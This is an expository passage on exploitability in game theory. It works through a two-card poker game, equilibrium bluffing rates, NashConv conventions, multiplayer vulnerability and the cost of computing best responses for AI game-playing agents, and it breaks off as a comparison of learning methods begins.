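# Exploitability: measuring how much an AI agent can lose to its worst opponent

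## Games with hidden information, strategies and best responses

Exploitability measures how much a player's strategy loses, on average, to the opponent best suited to beating it. The measure comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Poker programmers have long used it to judge how far a program is from unbeatable play. It suits poker because the cards are hidden. Someone who plays every strong hand one way and every weak hand another soon reveals which kind they hold, and an opponent who notices can win from them steadily. Software agents that bid or bargain for an owner have a similar problem, since each holds information, such as the highest price the owner would pay, that the other side could benefit from inferring.

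A card game small enough to solve with pencil and paper is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### A game with two cards

*Stripped-Down Poker* (Reiley, Urbancic and Walker, 2008) presents the game as a classroom exercise for economics students. Two players each put 1 chip into the pot. Player 1 draws a card, which is High or Low with equal probability, and looks at it without showing it to player 2. Player 1 then either folds, which gives the pot to player 2, or bets 1 more chip. After a bet, player 2 can fold and concede the pot, or call by adding 1 chip. If player 2 calls, player 1 wins the pot if the card is High, and player 2 wins it if the card is Low.

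| Card | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's result | Player 2's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or Low | folds | (no move) | −1 | +1 |
| High or Low | bets | folds | +1 | −1 |
| High | bets | calls | +2 | −2 |
| Low | bets | calls | −2 | +2 |

The two results in every row add up to zero, so this is a *zero-sum* game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a *general-sum* game, the total can differ from one outcome to the next. A sale is general-sum because the buyer and seller can both end up better off.

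When player 2 has to answer a bet, the game is in one of two states, depending on whether the card is High or Low, and player 2 cannot tell which. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable states an *information set*. Player 1, who has seen the card, has two information sets with one state in each. Formally, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) places two histories of play in the same set if the player about to act has made the same private and public observations in both. In chess, where both sides see the whole board, every information set holds one history.

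Player 2 therefore has to treat both states alike, and cannot call only the bluffs and fold to the High cards.

A *pure strategy* is a complete plan that names one action for every information set. Player 1 has four (bet or fold on High, combined with bet or fold on Low) and player 2 has two. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a *mixed strategy* as a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. For his poker example, he found it easier to give the probability of each action in each situation, because two mixed strategies that lead to the same frequencies everywhere describe the same behaviour. From here on, "strategy" means these action probabilities.

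Two numbers then describe all the play that matters in the High/Low game. Player 1 should always bet on High, since betting wins at least 1 chip and folding loses 1. What remains open is *b*, the probability that player 1 bets on Low (a bluff), and *c*, the probability that player 2 calls. With a High card player 1 wins 1 chip if player 2 folds and 2 if player 2 calls, so 1 + *c* on average. With a Low card a bluff brings in 1 − 3*c* on average, and a fold costs 1. Each card comes up half the time, so player 1's *expected payoff*, the average result per hand over a long run of hands, is

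$$u_1(b,c)=\tfrac12(1+c)+\tfrac12\big[b(1-3c)-(1-b)\big]=\tfrac12\,(c+2b-3bc).$$

### Why hidden information forces players to randomise

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most possible against a given strategy. If player 1 never bluffs, a bet always means High, so player 2's best response is to fold to every bet. But if player 2 always folds, player 1's best response is to bet with every card. Player 2 should then call every bet, so player 1 should stop bluffing, which restarts the cycle. No pair of pure strategies (plans followed without variation) is stable in this game, because one player can always gain by switching.

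Player 1 can solve this problem by bluffing just often enough that calling and folding earn player 2 the same amount on average. Turocy calculates this frequency in *Covering Your Posterior*. Let *p* be the probability that player 1 holds High, given a bet. Calling earns player 2 an average of 2(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, and folding earns −1, so the two are equal when *p* is 3/4. Player 1 brings *p* to that level by betting on every High card and on one Low card in three. Similarly, player 2 has to call two bets in three to make bluffing and folding equally good for player 1 with a Low card.

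The resulting pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*: neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The High/Low game has exactly one. Calculating it does not involve nerve or reading faces. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn similarly argued that bluffing in general falls within the ordinary theory of games, although people treat it as a matter of psychology.

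Mixing also occurs in larger games. Nash solved a three-player version, again with only high and low cards, and found a single equilibrium. In it, the last player to act bets on about 64 percent of low cards after two passes, while the player in the middle seat bluffs with about 4 percent of them. The right amount of bluffing depends on the seat, the size of the bets and who still has to act.

With *b* at 1/3, the terms in *c* cancel out of the formula above, and player 1 earns 1/3 of a chip per hand whatever player 2 does. With *c* at 2/3 the terms in *b* cancel, and player 1 cannot earn more than 1/3 by any means. That these two figures coincide is no accident. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that they do so in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, a result known as the minimax theorem. In the notation of Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, where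 σ stands for a mixed strategy, *s* for a pure one and *u*₁ for player 1's expected payoff, it reads

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{s_2}u_1(\sigma_1,s_2)=\min_{\sigma_2}\max_{s_1}u_1(s_1,\sigma_2).$$

The left side is the most that player 1 can guarantee against an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest ceiling that player 2 can put on player 1's winnings. Their common amount is the *game value*, here 1/3 of a chip per hand for player 1 and −1/3 for player 2. (If the players swap seats after every hand, the value for each is zero.)

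In general-sum games, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria, so no single number measures what correct play is worth to that player. One of Nash's small examples has an equilibrium in which the players earn 1 and 2, and another in which they earn 2 and 1.

A best response can itself be easy to exploit. A player who knows the opponent's strategy never needs to randomise, because the expected payoff of a mixture is the average of the payoffs of the plans in it, and at least one plan must do as well as the average. Player 2's best response is to call every time if player 1 bluffs with more than a third of Low cards, and to fold every time if player 1 bluffs less. But a player 2 who always calls is easily exploited by an opponent who bets only on High. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, identify this as the basic tension of such games: equilibrium play is safe but wins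 less than it could against weak opponents, while a best response wins more but risks heavy losses if the player has misjudged the opponent.

### Where an artificial player's strategy comes from

Few interesting games can be solved by hand, so programs usually learn to play them. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In *self-play*, the program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the developers don't need to find good opponents elsewhere.

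Self-play with hidden information can fail to settle on a strategy, as the High/Low game suggests. If each side keeps switching to a best response to the other's latest strategy, the two cycle endlessly through never bluffing, always folding, always bluffing and always calling. One remedy is counterfactual regret minimisation, which records how much better the player would have done by choosing each action at each information set. It then shifts probability towards the actions the player most regrets not choosing, and keeps the average of all the strategies instead of the last one. Caen and colleagues ran it for a million iterations on Leduc Hold'em, a research version of poker with six cards, two rounds of betting and 936 information sets, until a best response could gain less than a millionth of a unit per hand. The result was a lookup table giving a probability for every legal action at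 every information set.

Li and colleagues organise self-play in stages. Their system uses language models to write and revise game-playing programs, and all the candidate programs in a stage face the same fixed opponent. When the candidates stop improving, the best one must confirm its standing in a separate tournament. The system then freezes it and makes it the opponent for the next stage.

A general-purpose language model can also play without being trained for the game, if a prompt describes the rules and the current situation and asks for a move. This produces a strategy in the game-theoretic sense, because the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and software picks from them. The model, the prompt and the sampling settings together therefore determine how likely each action is at each information set. Even if nobody has written these probabilities down, anyone with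 access to this setup can estimate them by posing the same situation many times and counting the answers.

Developers usually leave an agent's table, network or prompt unchanged between releases, so other people can study it as a fixed object. Caen and colleagues observe that even the poker programs that beat top human players use a fixed strategy and do not adapt to their opponents. An agent that takes earlier hands into account still follows one rule, with a longer history as its input, and an analyst can treat the whole match as a single larger game. An agent that continues training after release is different because its rule changes.

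### What the adversary knows

The *target* is the agent whose strategy is under test, and the *adversary* is the opponent chosen or trained to do as well as possible against it. The standard assumption is that the adversary knows the target's full strategy, meaning every probability at every information set, but not the target's private information or the outcomes of its random draws. In the High/Low game, for example, the adversary may know that the target bluffs one time in three when it holds a Low card, but not whether the current bet is a bluff.

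That last restriction matters. When Reiley and colleagues demonstrate the game, the instructor plays as player 1 and decides when to bluff using a private device, such as a glance at the second hand of a watch. Turocy points out that the student's expected earnings then do not depend on how often the student calls. If the student can also see the watch, this changes. On the seconds that mean "no bluff", a bet must be High, so the student folds. On the others, the instructor would have bet on either card, so the student calls. The instructor's average winnings drop from 1/3 of a chip to zero, although the bluffing frequency is still exactly right. Conitzer makes the same distinction in general between committing to a mixed strategy and drawing a pure strategy at random, then letting the opponent see it. In software, the random-number generator plays the role of the watch, and the standard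 assumption excludes an adversary who can predict its output.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by publishing an equilibrium strategy. Conitzer shows that the best mixed strategies to commit to publicly are exactly those that guarantee the game value. A player using any other strategy can lose by revealing it. Assuming the opponent knows the full strategy gives an upper bound on that loss, because an opponent who knows less cannot do better on average.

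Outside zero-sum games, a player can even benefit when her opponent knows her strategy. In Conitzer's example, the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Up earns the row player more than Down whatever the column player does, so he expects Up and answers Left, and each earns 1. If she visibly commits to Down, his best response is Right and she earns 2. If she commits to a mixture with slightly more than half its weight on Down, he still chooses Right and she earns close to 2.5. His best response happens to help her here, whereas in a zero-sum game an opponent's best response is always the worst one for the target.

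An adversary with full knowledge is fairly realistic for an agent on general sale, because a buyer can play against a private copy as often as patience and computing power allow before meeting the same agent with real stakes. If the agent has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained network, an adversary who also has the prompt and settings can compute the agent's probabilities directly. Adversaries can also estimate them more slowly through repeated play, and having many copies in use makes this easier. Turocy tells his students that the same probability of 3/4 applies whether they play one friend repeatedly or a series of strangers once each. Likewise, a thousand customers who each deal once with a copy of one agent have, between them, a thousand observations of one strategy.

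Playing a best response, however, requires the ability to work it out as well as knowledge of how the opponent plays. Turocy ran the High/Low game in four class sections, with eight students in each role and new random pairings every round, and projected the results on a screen after each round. Two sections saw only how many players had bet or folded with each card. In those sections, players 1 bluffed too much throughout, and players 2 called less than two-thirds of the time, when the best response would have been to call every bet. The other two sections also saw the share of bets made with High cards, and their bluffing stayed close to the equilibrium rate. Four sessions is a small sample, but both groups had the data needed to calculate that share, and only the students who were shown it made good use of the data.

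The assumption is harsh when players meet only a few times and nobody pools the records. A player who bluffs with half of the Low cards instead of a third will show a Low card in one of every three called bets, compared with one in four for an equilibrium player. That gap reaches twice the standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise, only after a little over a hundred called bets. In the comments on *simplified poker*, a post on the forum LessWrong, readers discussing a fifty-round match doubted for similar reasons that there would be time to identify and exploit a weak opponent.

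StratFormer, a neural network built by Caen and colleagues, illustrates the shortfall. It plays Leduc Hold'em against an unfamiliar opponent and keeps running counts of how often that opponent folds, calls and raises. Against the wildest test opponent, StratFormer won 0.84 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a standard unit of stakes in poker), while a best response would have won 1.26. Against a mildly passive opponent, it roughly broke even, while a best response would have won 0.15. StratFormer had also trained on fifty opponents generated by the same method as the test opponents, an advantage it would not have against a real stranger.

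In Reny and Robson's *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, each player assigns some probability to the opponent having found out his mixed strategy. An agent's owner could do the same. The probability would have to be close to one for an agent that anyone can download, and much lower for one that plays a few dozen hands against strangers and then stops playing.

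## What exploitability measures

An adversary who plays a best response holds the target to the lowest average result that its strategy can produce. Exploitability is the gap between that result and the game value, which the target could have guaranteed itself. For a strategy σ₁ of player 1 in a two-player zero-sum game, Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, gives the formula

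$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma_1)=v_1-\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2),$$

where *v*₁ is the game value for player 1 and σ₂ ranges over all of player 2's strategies. The formula for player 2 is the same with the roles reversed. No strategy guarantees more than the game value, so exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy belongs to an equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, any of them will do. As *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes, players in a two-player zero-sum game can each take their strategy from a different equilibrium and the resulting pair is still an equilibrium.

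Subtracting from the game value corrects for any advantage the rules give one player. In the High/Low game, player 2 loses 1/3 of a chip per hand even with perfect play, so only losses beyond that count as exploitability.

### A guarantee against every opponent

Suppose σ₁ has exploitability ε, and let τ be any strategy at all for player 2. Then

$$u_1(\sigma_1,\tau)\;\ge\;\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\;=\;v_1-\varepsilon.$$

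The inequality holds because the minimum is taken over a set of strategies that includes τ, and the equality is the definition rearranged. So player 1 earns at least *v*₁ − ε on average against any opponent. A best response holds player 1 to exactly that amount, so the bound is tight.

The proof assumes nothing about the opponent's skill or knowledge, and it allows the opponent to change strategy from hand to hand. As long as the target keeps to σ₁ and makes fresh random draws, the inequality applies to each hand regardless of earlier hands, so the target's expected total over *n* hands is at least *n*(*v*₁ − ε). *Student of Games* (2021) describes the case ε = 0 as perfect defence. The guarantee applies only to averages, and only in the game the analyst specified.

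### The High/Low game worked in full

If player 1 bluffs on a Low card with probability *b* and player 2 calls with probability *c*, player 1's expected payoff is ½(*c* + 2*b* − 3*bc*). This is ½ − *b*/2 if player 2 always calls and *b* if player 2 always folds. If player 2 calls only some of the time, the payoff is between these two values, so player 1's worst case is the smaller of them. The worst case rises with *b* until the two values are equal at *b* = 1/3, then falls. The highest expected payoff player 1 can guarantee is therefore 1/3 of a chip, and the exploitability of any other bluffing rate is 1/3 minus its worst-case payoff.

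| Probability of bluffing on Low | Against a constant caller | Against a constant folder | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/6 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

A player who never bluffs earns 1/2 of a chip per hand from opponents who always call, more than the equilibrium strategy does. But the best response to this player is to fold to every bet, which leaves the player earning nothing. Someone who saw only the games against callers would wrongly prefer never bluffing to the equilibrium strategy.

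When *b* is below 1/3, exploitability is 1/3 − *b*, and when *b* is above 1/3, it is (*b* − 1/3)/2. Bluffing too rarely therefore makes player 1 twice as exploitable as bluffing too often by the same margin. The difference between the extremes is larger for player 2. Always folding has an exploitability of 2/3, because player 1 can then bluff with every Low card and win 1 chip each hand, while always calling has an exploitability of only 1/6.

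All of these figures depend on the stakes. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, solves a nearly identical game for any ante and bet. With an ante of 1 chip and a bet of 2, the game value rises to 1/2 and the correct bluffing rate rises to one Low card in two. A player who still bluffs with one in three guarantees only 1/3, so a strategy that was unexploitable at the old stakes has an exploitability of 1/6 at the new ones.

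### NashConv and the factor of two

Most agents have to play both seats and so need a strategy for each. Researchers usually score the pair together, with a quantity called NashConv. For a set of strategies σ, one per player, it adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\sigma)=\sum_i\Big[\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\Big],$$

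where σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player *i*. In a two-player zero-sum game the payoffs *u*₁(σ) and *u*₂(σ) cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\sigma)=\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)+\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')=\mathrm{expl}(\sigma_1)+\mathrm{expl}(\sigma_2).$$

The last step works because a best response to σ₂ earns player 1 the game value plus whatever player 2 gives up by playing σ₂. The same holds for player 2, and the two game values sum to zero, so they cancel. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that an analyst can therefore compute the sum without knowing the game value, which is generally as hard to find as an equilibrium.

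Only the sums agree, though. If player 1 never bluffs and player 2 always folds, player 1 could gain 1 chip per hand by bluffing every time, and player 2 could gain nothing, since folding is already the best response. The exploitabilities of their strategies are 1/3 and 2/3, respectively. Player 1's possible gain mostly reflects how badly player 2 is playing, so it shouldn't be read as the exploitability of player 1's own strategy.

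Authors also disagree about what to call these quantities. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use "exploitability" and "NashConv" as two names for the sum, and *Easy as ABCs* (2024) also reports the sum as exploitability. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which documents a software library of games that many of these studies use, divides NashConv by the number of players. (If the payoffs add up to a constant other than zero, as in chess scored 1, ½ and 0, it subtracts the constant before dividing.) Timbers and colleagues and Li and colleagues define exploitability in the same way, and Caen and colleagues report half of NashConv. Ganzfried uses the largest single gain instead of the sum or the average. He presents this as an extension of a two-player version, which takes the larger of the two strategies' exploitabilities, but the largest gain can differ from the larger exploitability, as it does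 for the pair above.

| Quantity | Never bluff, always fold | Called "exploitability" by |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both players' possible gains (NashConv) | 1 | Martin and Sandholm; *Easy as ABCs* |
| NashConv divided by the number of players | 1/2 | *OpenSpiel*; Timbers and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Largest gain open to any one player | 1 | Ganzfried, for any number of players |
| Larger of the two strategies' exploitabilities | 2/3 | Ganzfried, for two-player zero-sum games |

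All four versions are zero at an equilibrium and only there, but their values differ elsewhere. The halved version has the most direct meaning for an agent that changes seats after every hand. If the agent played this pair of strategies against a best response, it would earn 0 in the first seat and lose 1 chip in the second, an average loss of 1/2 chip per hand.

Readers can easily miss the factor of two between NashConv and exploitability. Li and colleagues report an exploitability of about 0.91 for one of their programs on Leduc Hold'em, and Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv of 4.74 for uniformly random play. Assuming that both use the same stakes, a reader who compared the numbers directly would conclude that random play is about five times as exploitable as the program, when the true ratio is about 2.6. Timbers and colleagues at one point mistakenly describe a NashConv figure as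 the exploitability of their agents. Poker papers often give both quantities in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g). For example, a NashConv of 100 mbb/g corresponds to an exploitability of 50 mbb/g. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which tried to reproduce published results, found both quantities in the original papers and had to choose one before comparing results.

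### What exploitability is often confused with

*Regret*, as Martin and Sandholm define it, is the most that a player could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs, so it depends on the opponents' actual strategies. If player 1 never bluffs against an opponent who always calls, player 1 has no regret, because no strategy earns more than 1/2 against that opponent, but has an exploitability of 1/3. An equilibrium player facing an opponent who always folds has an exploitability of zero but a regret of 2/3, because bluffing every time would have earned a full chip.

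In work on learning algorithms, regret usually covers a whole sequence of plays. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) defines it as the average gain a player would have made by using the best single strategy throughout. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' regrets cover the same sequence of strategy pairs, their sum equals the NashConv of the players' average strategies. This is why programs that minimise regret in self-play keep the average strategy, and why that average becomes hard to exploit.

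An agent's loss to one opponent gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc Hold'em with a standard reinforcement learning method, then matched it against a program trained by regret minimisation. The agent lost 0.72 per game. Against exact best responses, it would have lost 2.39 per game on average across the two seats.

Random opponents are also a poor substitute for an adversary. If player 2 in the High/Low game decides by tossing a coin, player 1 earns 1/4 + *b*/4. This is highest when player 1 bluffs with every Low card, so a test against random opponents would rank one of the two most exploitable bluffing rates first.

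Exploitability assumes an adversary who uses only the moves and information that the rules allow. It therefore doesn't cover exploits in the computer security sense, which make software do something its designers did not intend. Ferguson and Ferguson mention a Californian casino where someone looked at the cards through a hole in the ceiling and passed the information to a player. If player 2 could see player 1's card this way, she would call the bluffs and fold to the High cards. The equilibrium strategy would then lose 1/6 of a chip per hand instead of winning 1/3, but its exploitability would still be zero. If someone breaks into an agent's memory and it reveals its owner's highest price, the agent has the same kind of problem, and no change to its bidding strategy would fix that.

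### Safe play that wins little

Exploitability doesn't measure how well an agent takes advantage of its opponents' mistakes. When Caen and colleagues ran their equilibrium table against their wildest test opponent, it won 0.018 big blinds per hand, while StratFormer, their adaptive program, won 0.84 on the same deals. Against the equilibrium table, StratFormer lost 0.086. The table lost 0.037 playing against itself, which must be sampling noise.

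The table's result against the wild opponent also looks like noise, because of how Caen and colleagues built their opponents. They started from the equilibrium strategy and changed its probabilities only in situations where it already mixed several actions. An equilibrium player makes the opponent indifferent between those actions, as player 1 does in the High/Low game by bluffing at the correct rate. The opponent therefore loses nothing by choosing them in the wrong proportions until the other player adjusts. An opponent loses money to an equilibrium player only by doing something the equilibrium never does, such as folding a High card.

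Unexploitable strategies can differ greatly in how they profit from an opponent's mistakes. Ferguson and Ferguson report a result of Cutler's about games in which player 1 chooses the size of the bet. Suppose the ante is 1 chip and the largest allowed bet is 2. Player 1 should then always bet 2. If player 1 mistakenly bets 1, player 2 can call with any probability from 2/3 to 1 without becoming exploitable. If player 2 calls with probability 2/3, it gains nothing extra from small bluffs. If it always calls, it gains nothing extra from small bets on High cards. At any probability in between, it profits from both mistakes. Exploitability is zero for all of these strategies, so an owner choosing among them would need to know which mistakes opponents tend to make.

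### Equal exploitability and unequal risk

Never bluffing and always bluffing both have an exploitability of 1/3 and average zero against a best response. But a player who never bluffs can lose at most 1 chip in a hand, while one who always bluffs loses 2 whenever they hold a Low card and the opponent calls.

Against an opponent who always folds, the player who never bluffs is equally likely to win or lose 1 chip on each hand. Against an opponent who always calls, the player who always bluffs is equally likely to win or lose 2. After 100 hands, the chance of being more than 20 chips down is about 2 percent for the first player and about 14 percent for the second. If a loss of 20 chips would bankrupt the owner, the first strategy is safer.

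An analyst could address this by reporting the spread of losses next to the exploitability. That seems simpler than replacing chips with a scale on which large losses count for more. With such a scale, the opponent's winnings would no longer be the exact opposite of the owner's payoff, and the opponent who wins the most chips might not be the one who harms the owner most.

In games that end only in a win, a loss or a draw, exploitability can fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the adversary wins every game against either. They suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win, which distinguishes the two programs.

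### Three or more players

The guarantee relied on the minimax theorem and on a single opponent whose gains are the target's losses. Neither holds once there is a third player. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that adding a player amounts to giving up the zero-sum property, since any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who makes no moves and whose payoff offsets the other two players' combined payoff.

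Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, use a three-player voting game to show that a player can lose while using an equilibrium strategy. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, each gets 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third loses 1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. A player who follows the first equilibrium against two opponents who follow the second loses 1 every time, although all three are playing equilibrium strategies and nobody has colluded.

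The best a player can guarantee in this game is an average loss of 1/2, by tossing a coin. Exploitability can therefore be measured from two baselines, whereas a two-player zero-sum game has only one. A player who always chooses 0 can lose 1, which is 1 worse than the equilibrium payoff of 0 but only 1/2 worse than the best guarantee. Ge and colleagues prove that in some symmetric games no strategy guarantees an equal share of the payoff, which is zero here, unless all the opponents use the same strategy and are limited in how they adapt.

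*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses the first baseline, defining a strategy's *vulnerability* as the payoff it earns alongside the strategies it trained with, minus the payoff it earns against the worst set of new opponents. In one example, player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. It is an equilibrium for player 0 to relax while the other two attack each other. Neither of them gains by switching to attack player 0 alone, because doing so leaves it exposed to the other. But if both attack player 0, each gains an amount β and player 0 loses 2β. NashConv at this equilibrium is zero, because it measures only what each player could gain by switching alone. Player 0 could have avoided the risk by defending, which always earns zero.

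The same caution applies to numbers from larger games. Ganzfried's algorithm reached an exploitability of 0.0016 on a three-player version of Kuhn poker with five cards, so no player could gain more than 0.0016 by changing strategy while the other two kept theirs. The figure doesn't measure how much a player would lose if the other two changed their play. *Preference-CFR* (2024) separates the two ideas by using "exploitability" only for two-player games and "NashConv" for games with more players.

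In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, Nash and Shapley calculated how much an alliance of two players could take from the third in a game with High and Low cards. When the ante equals the bet, the third player to act expects to win about 0.121 of an ante per hand at the equilibrium, but can guarantee only about 0.016 if the first two players join forces. For each of the other two players, the guarantee against an alliance is only about 0.01 of an ante below the equilibrium result. These guarantees assume that the lone player switches to the best defence against an alliance, and continuing to play the equilibrium strategy could do worse.

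Allies who don't know the target's strategy may need to coordinate their random choices. In Nash and Shapley's game, players 1 and 3 hold player 2 to the guaranteed amount by using one joint plan with probability 8/11 and another with probability 3/11, so they need a shared signal to choose between the plans. If allies know the target's strategy, they need only one agreed plan, because some combination of fixed plans lowers the target's payoff at least as much as any mixture.

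A player can also harm another without an alliance and without lowering its own result. When the ante is about 4 percent larger than the bet, Nash and Shapley's game has a range of equilibria that differ only in the second player's strategy. The second player's result is the same in all of them, but if that player moves from one end of the range to the other, about 0.007 of an ante per hand shifts from the first player to the third.

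Some multiplayer games are safer than these examples suggest. MacQueen and Wright prove that vulnerability is bounded when a game approximately breaks down into separate two-player games with constant total payoffs, and the equilibrium of the full game is close to an equilibrium in each of them. The example with players 1 and 2 attacking meets only the first condition. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest that self-play in multiplayer poker settles in a region where both conditions roughly hold. That could explain why self-play programs have beaten professionals in multiplayer poker, where the two-player guarantee does not apply.

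## Calculating and estimating exploitability

Measuring exploitability requires finding a best response to the target. In small games, a computer can calculate one exactly. In large games that would take too long, so researchers build or train an adversary, let it play the target and record how much it wins. This estimate may be too low.

### The exact calculation

The analyst first fixes the target's strategy. The adversary can then treat the target's moves like cards dealt from the deck, as random events with known probabilities. This leaves a single-player decision problem, which the analyst can solve by working backwards from the end of the game.

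At each of the adversary's information sets, the analyst lists the hidden states and weights each one by the probability that the deal and the target's choices lead to it. The weights can ignore the adversary's own earlier choices, because a player who forgets nothing has made the same choices in every state of the set. For each available action, the analyst multiplies the payoff in every state by that state's weight and adds up the products. The best response takes the action with the highest total. The analyst works backwards from the last decisions, because the value of an early action depends on how the adversary will play afterwards. The highest total at a later decision serves as the payoff of the action that leads to it.

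In the High/Low game, suppose the target is player 1 and bluffs on a Low card with probability *b*. Player 2 has one information set, reached after a bet. The state with a High card has weight 1/2, since player 1 always bets on High, and the state with a Low card has weight *b*/2. The totals for player 2 are

$$\text{call: }\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac b2(+2)=b-1,\qquad \text{fold: }\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac b2(-1)=-\tfrac{1+b}{2}.$$

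Calling has the higher total when *b* exceeds 1/3. If *b* is 1/2, for example, calling totals −1/2 and folding totals −3/4, so player 2 should call. Player 1 also folds a Low card in a quarter of all hands, which raises player 2's result by 1/4, to −1/4. With correct play by both sides, player 2 would get −1/3, so this target gives up 1/12 of a chip per hand.

The analyst must choose one action for the whole information set. A program that picked the best action in each state separately would play as if player 2 could see the card. It would calculate an exploitability of 1/2 for the equilibrium strategy, whose true exploitability is zero.

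### Why the cost explodes

A simple version of this calculation visits every point the game can reach. If each decision offers *k* actions and a game lasts *d* decisions, play can unfold in about *k*<sup>*d*</sup> ways, and each additional decision multiplies the work by *k*.

Leduc Hold'em has fewer than 10,000 states, and according to Timbers and colleagues, computing a best response takes about 30 microseconds if the target's strategy is a lookup table. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. A computer that handled a billion of them per second would need a little over a day. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), Johanson, Waugh and colleagues considered a full pass through a game as large as poker infeasible on the hardware of the time. They found a method that often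 avoids the full pass and divides well among many processors, which made exact results for limit hold'em programs possible. In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, and there are about 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, too many to go through with any hardware or programming method.

A small change to a game can make computing an exact best response impractical. In Liar's Dice, players roll dice in secret and take turns making higher and higher claims about how many dice on the table show a given face. With two dice per player, the OpenSpiel library took 10 seconds to compute a best response when the dice had three faces and 527 seconds when they had four. With five faces, it ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports these timings and presents faster software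 for the five-faced version and four other games of similar difficulty.

Their other four games are versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex, a board game, in which neither player sees the other's moves. Each game is played under two sets of rules. A player who tries to take an occupied cell chooses again under the classical rules and loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

| Game | States | Information sets | Game value for player 1 | Seconds per best-response calculation |
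|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-faced dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 11 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 27 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 27 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 47 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 47 |

The savings come from a compact way of writing strategies down, known as the sequence form. A player's strategy becomes a list with one number for each sequence of that player's own actions, giving the probability that the player would choose all of them. If *x* and *y* are the two players' lists, player 1's expected payoff is *x*ᵀ*Ay*, where the matrix *A* holds the payoffs weighted by the chance of each deal. Multiplying *A* by one player's list shows how much each of the other player's sequences would earn. In the High/Low game,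 this multiplication produces the totals *b* − 1 and −(1 + *b*)/2 from above. A backward pass through the information sets then selects the best actions. The sequence form is about a thousand times smaller than the game tree, and the software recomputes the entries of *A* when it needs them instead of storing them. (The formula that Rudolph and colleagues give for the software is NashConv, while the one in their main text is half of it.)

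An exact calculation also needs the target's probabilities at every information set. A small neural network can compute millions of these quickly. A language model answering one question at a time, at one second per answer, would need about six months to cover every information set in this version of Liar's Dice. This assumes the model reports its probabilities directly. In practice, an analyst may have to ask about each information set many times to estimate them.

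Dark Hex has a value of exactly 1 because player 1 can always win. Rudolph and colleagues checked a fixed winning plan for player 1 by calculating its expected result against an opponent who moves at random. A random opponent could play any legal line, so a plan that is certain to beat it also beats every other opponent. This check works only if the expected result is calculated exactly and equals 1, because even a long run of wins in sampled games could easily miss a single losing line.

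### What exact values showed about learning methods

Earlier researchers had mostly measured exact exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc Hold'em. For bigger games, they relied on matches between programs or on trained adversaries. Rudolph and colleagues used their exact calculations to compare seven learning methods across the five games.

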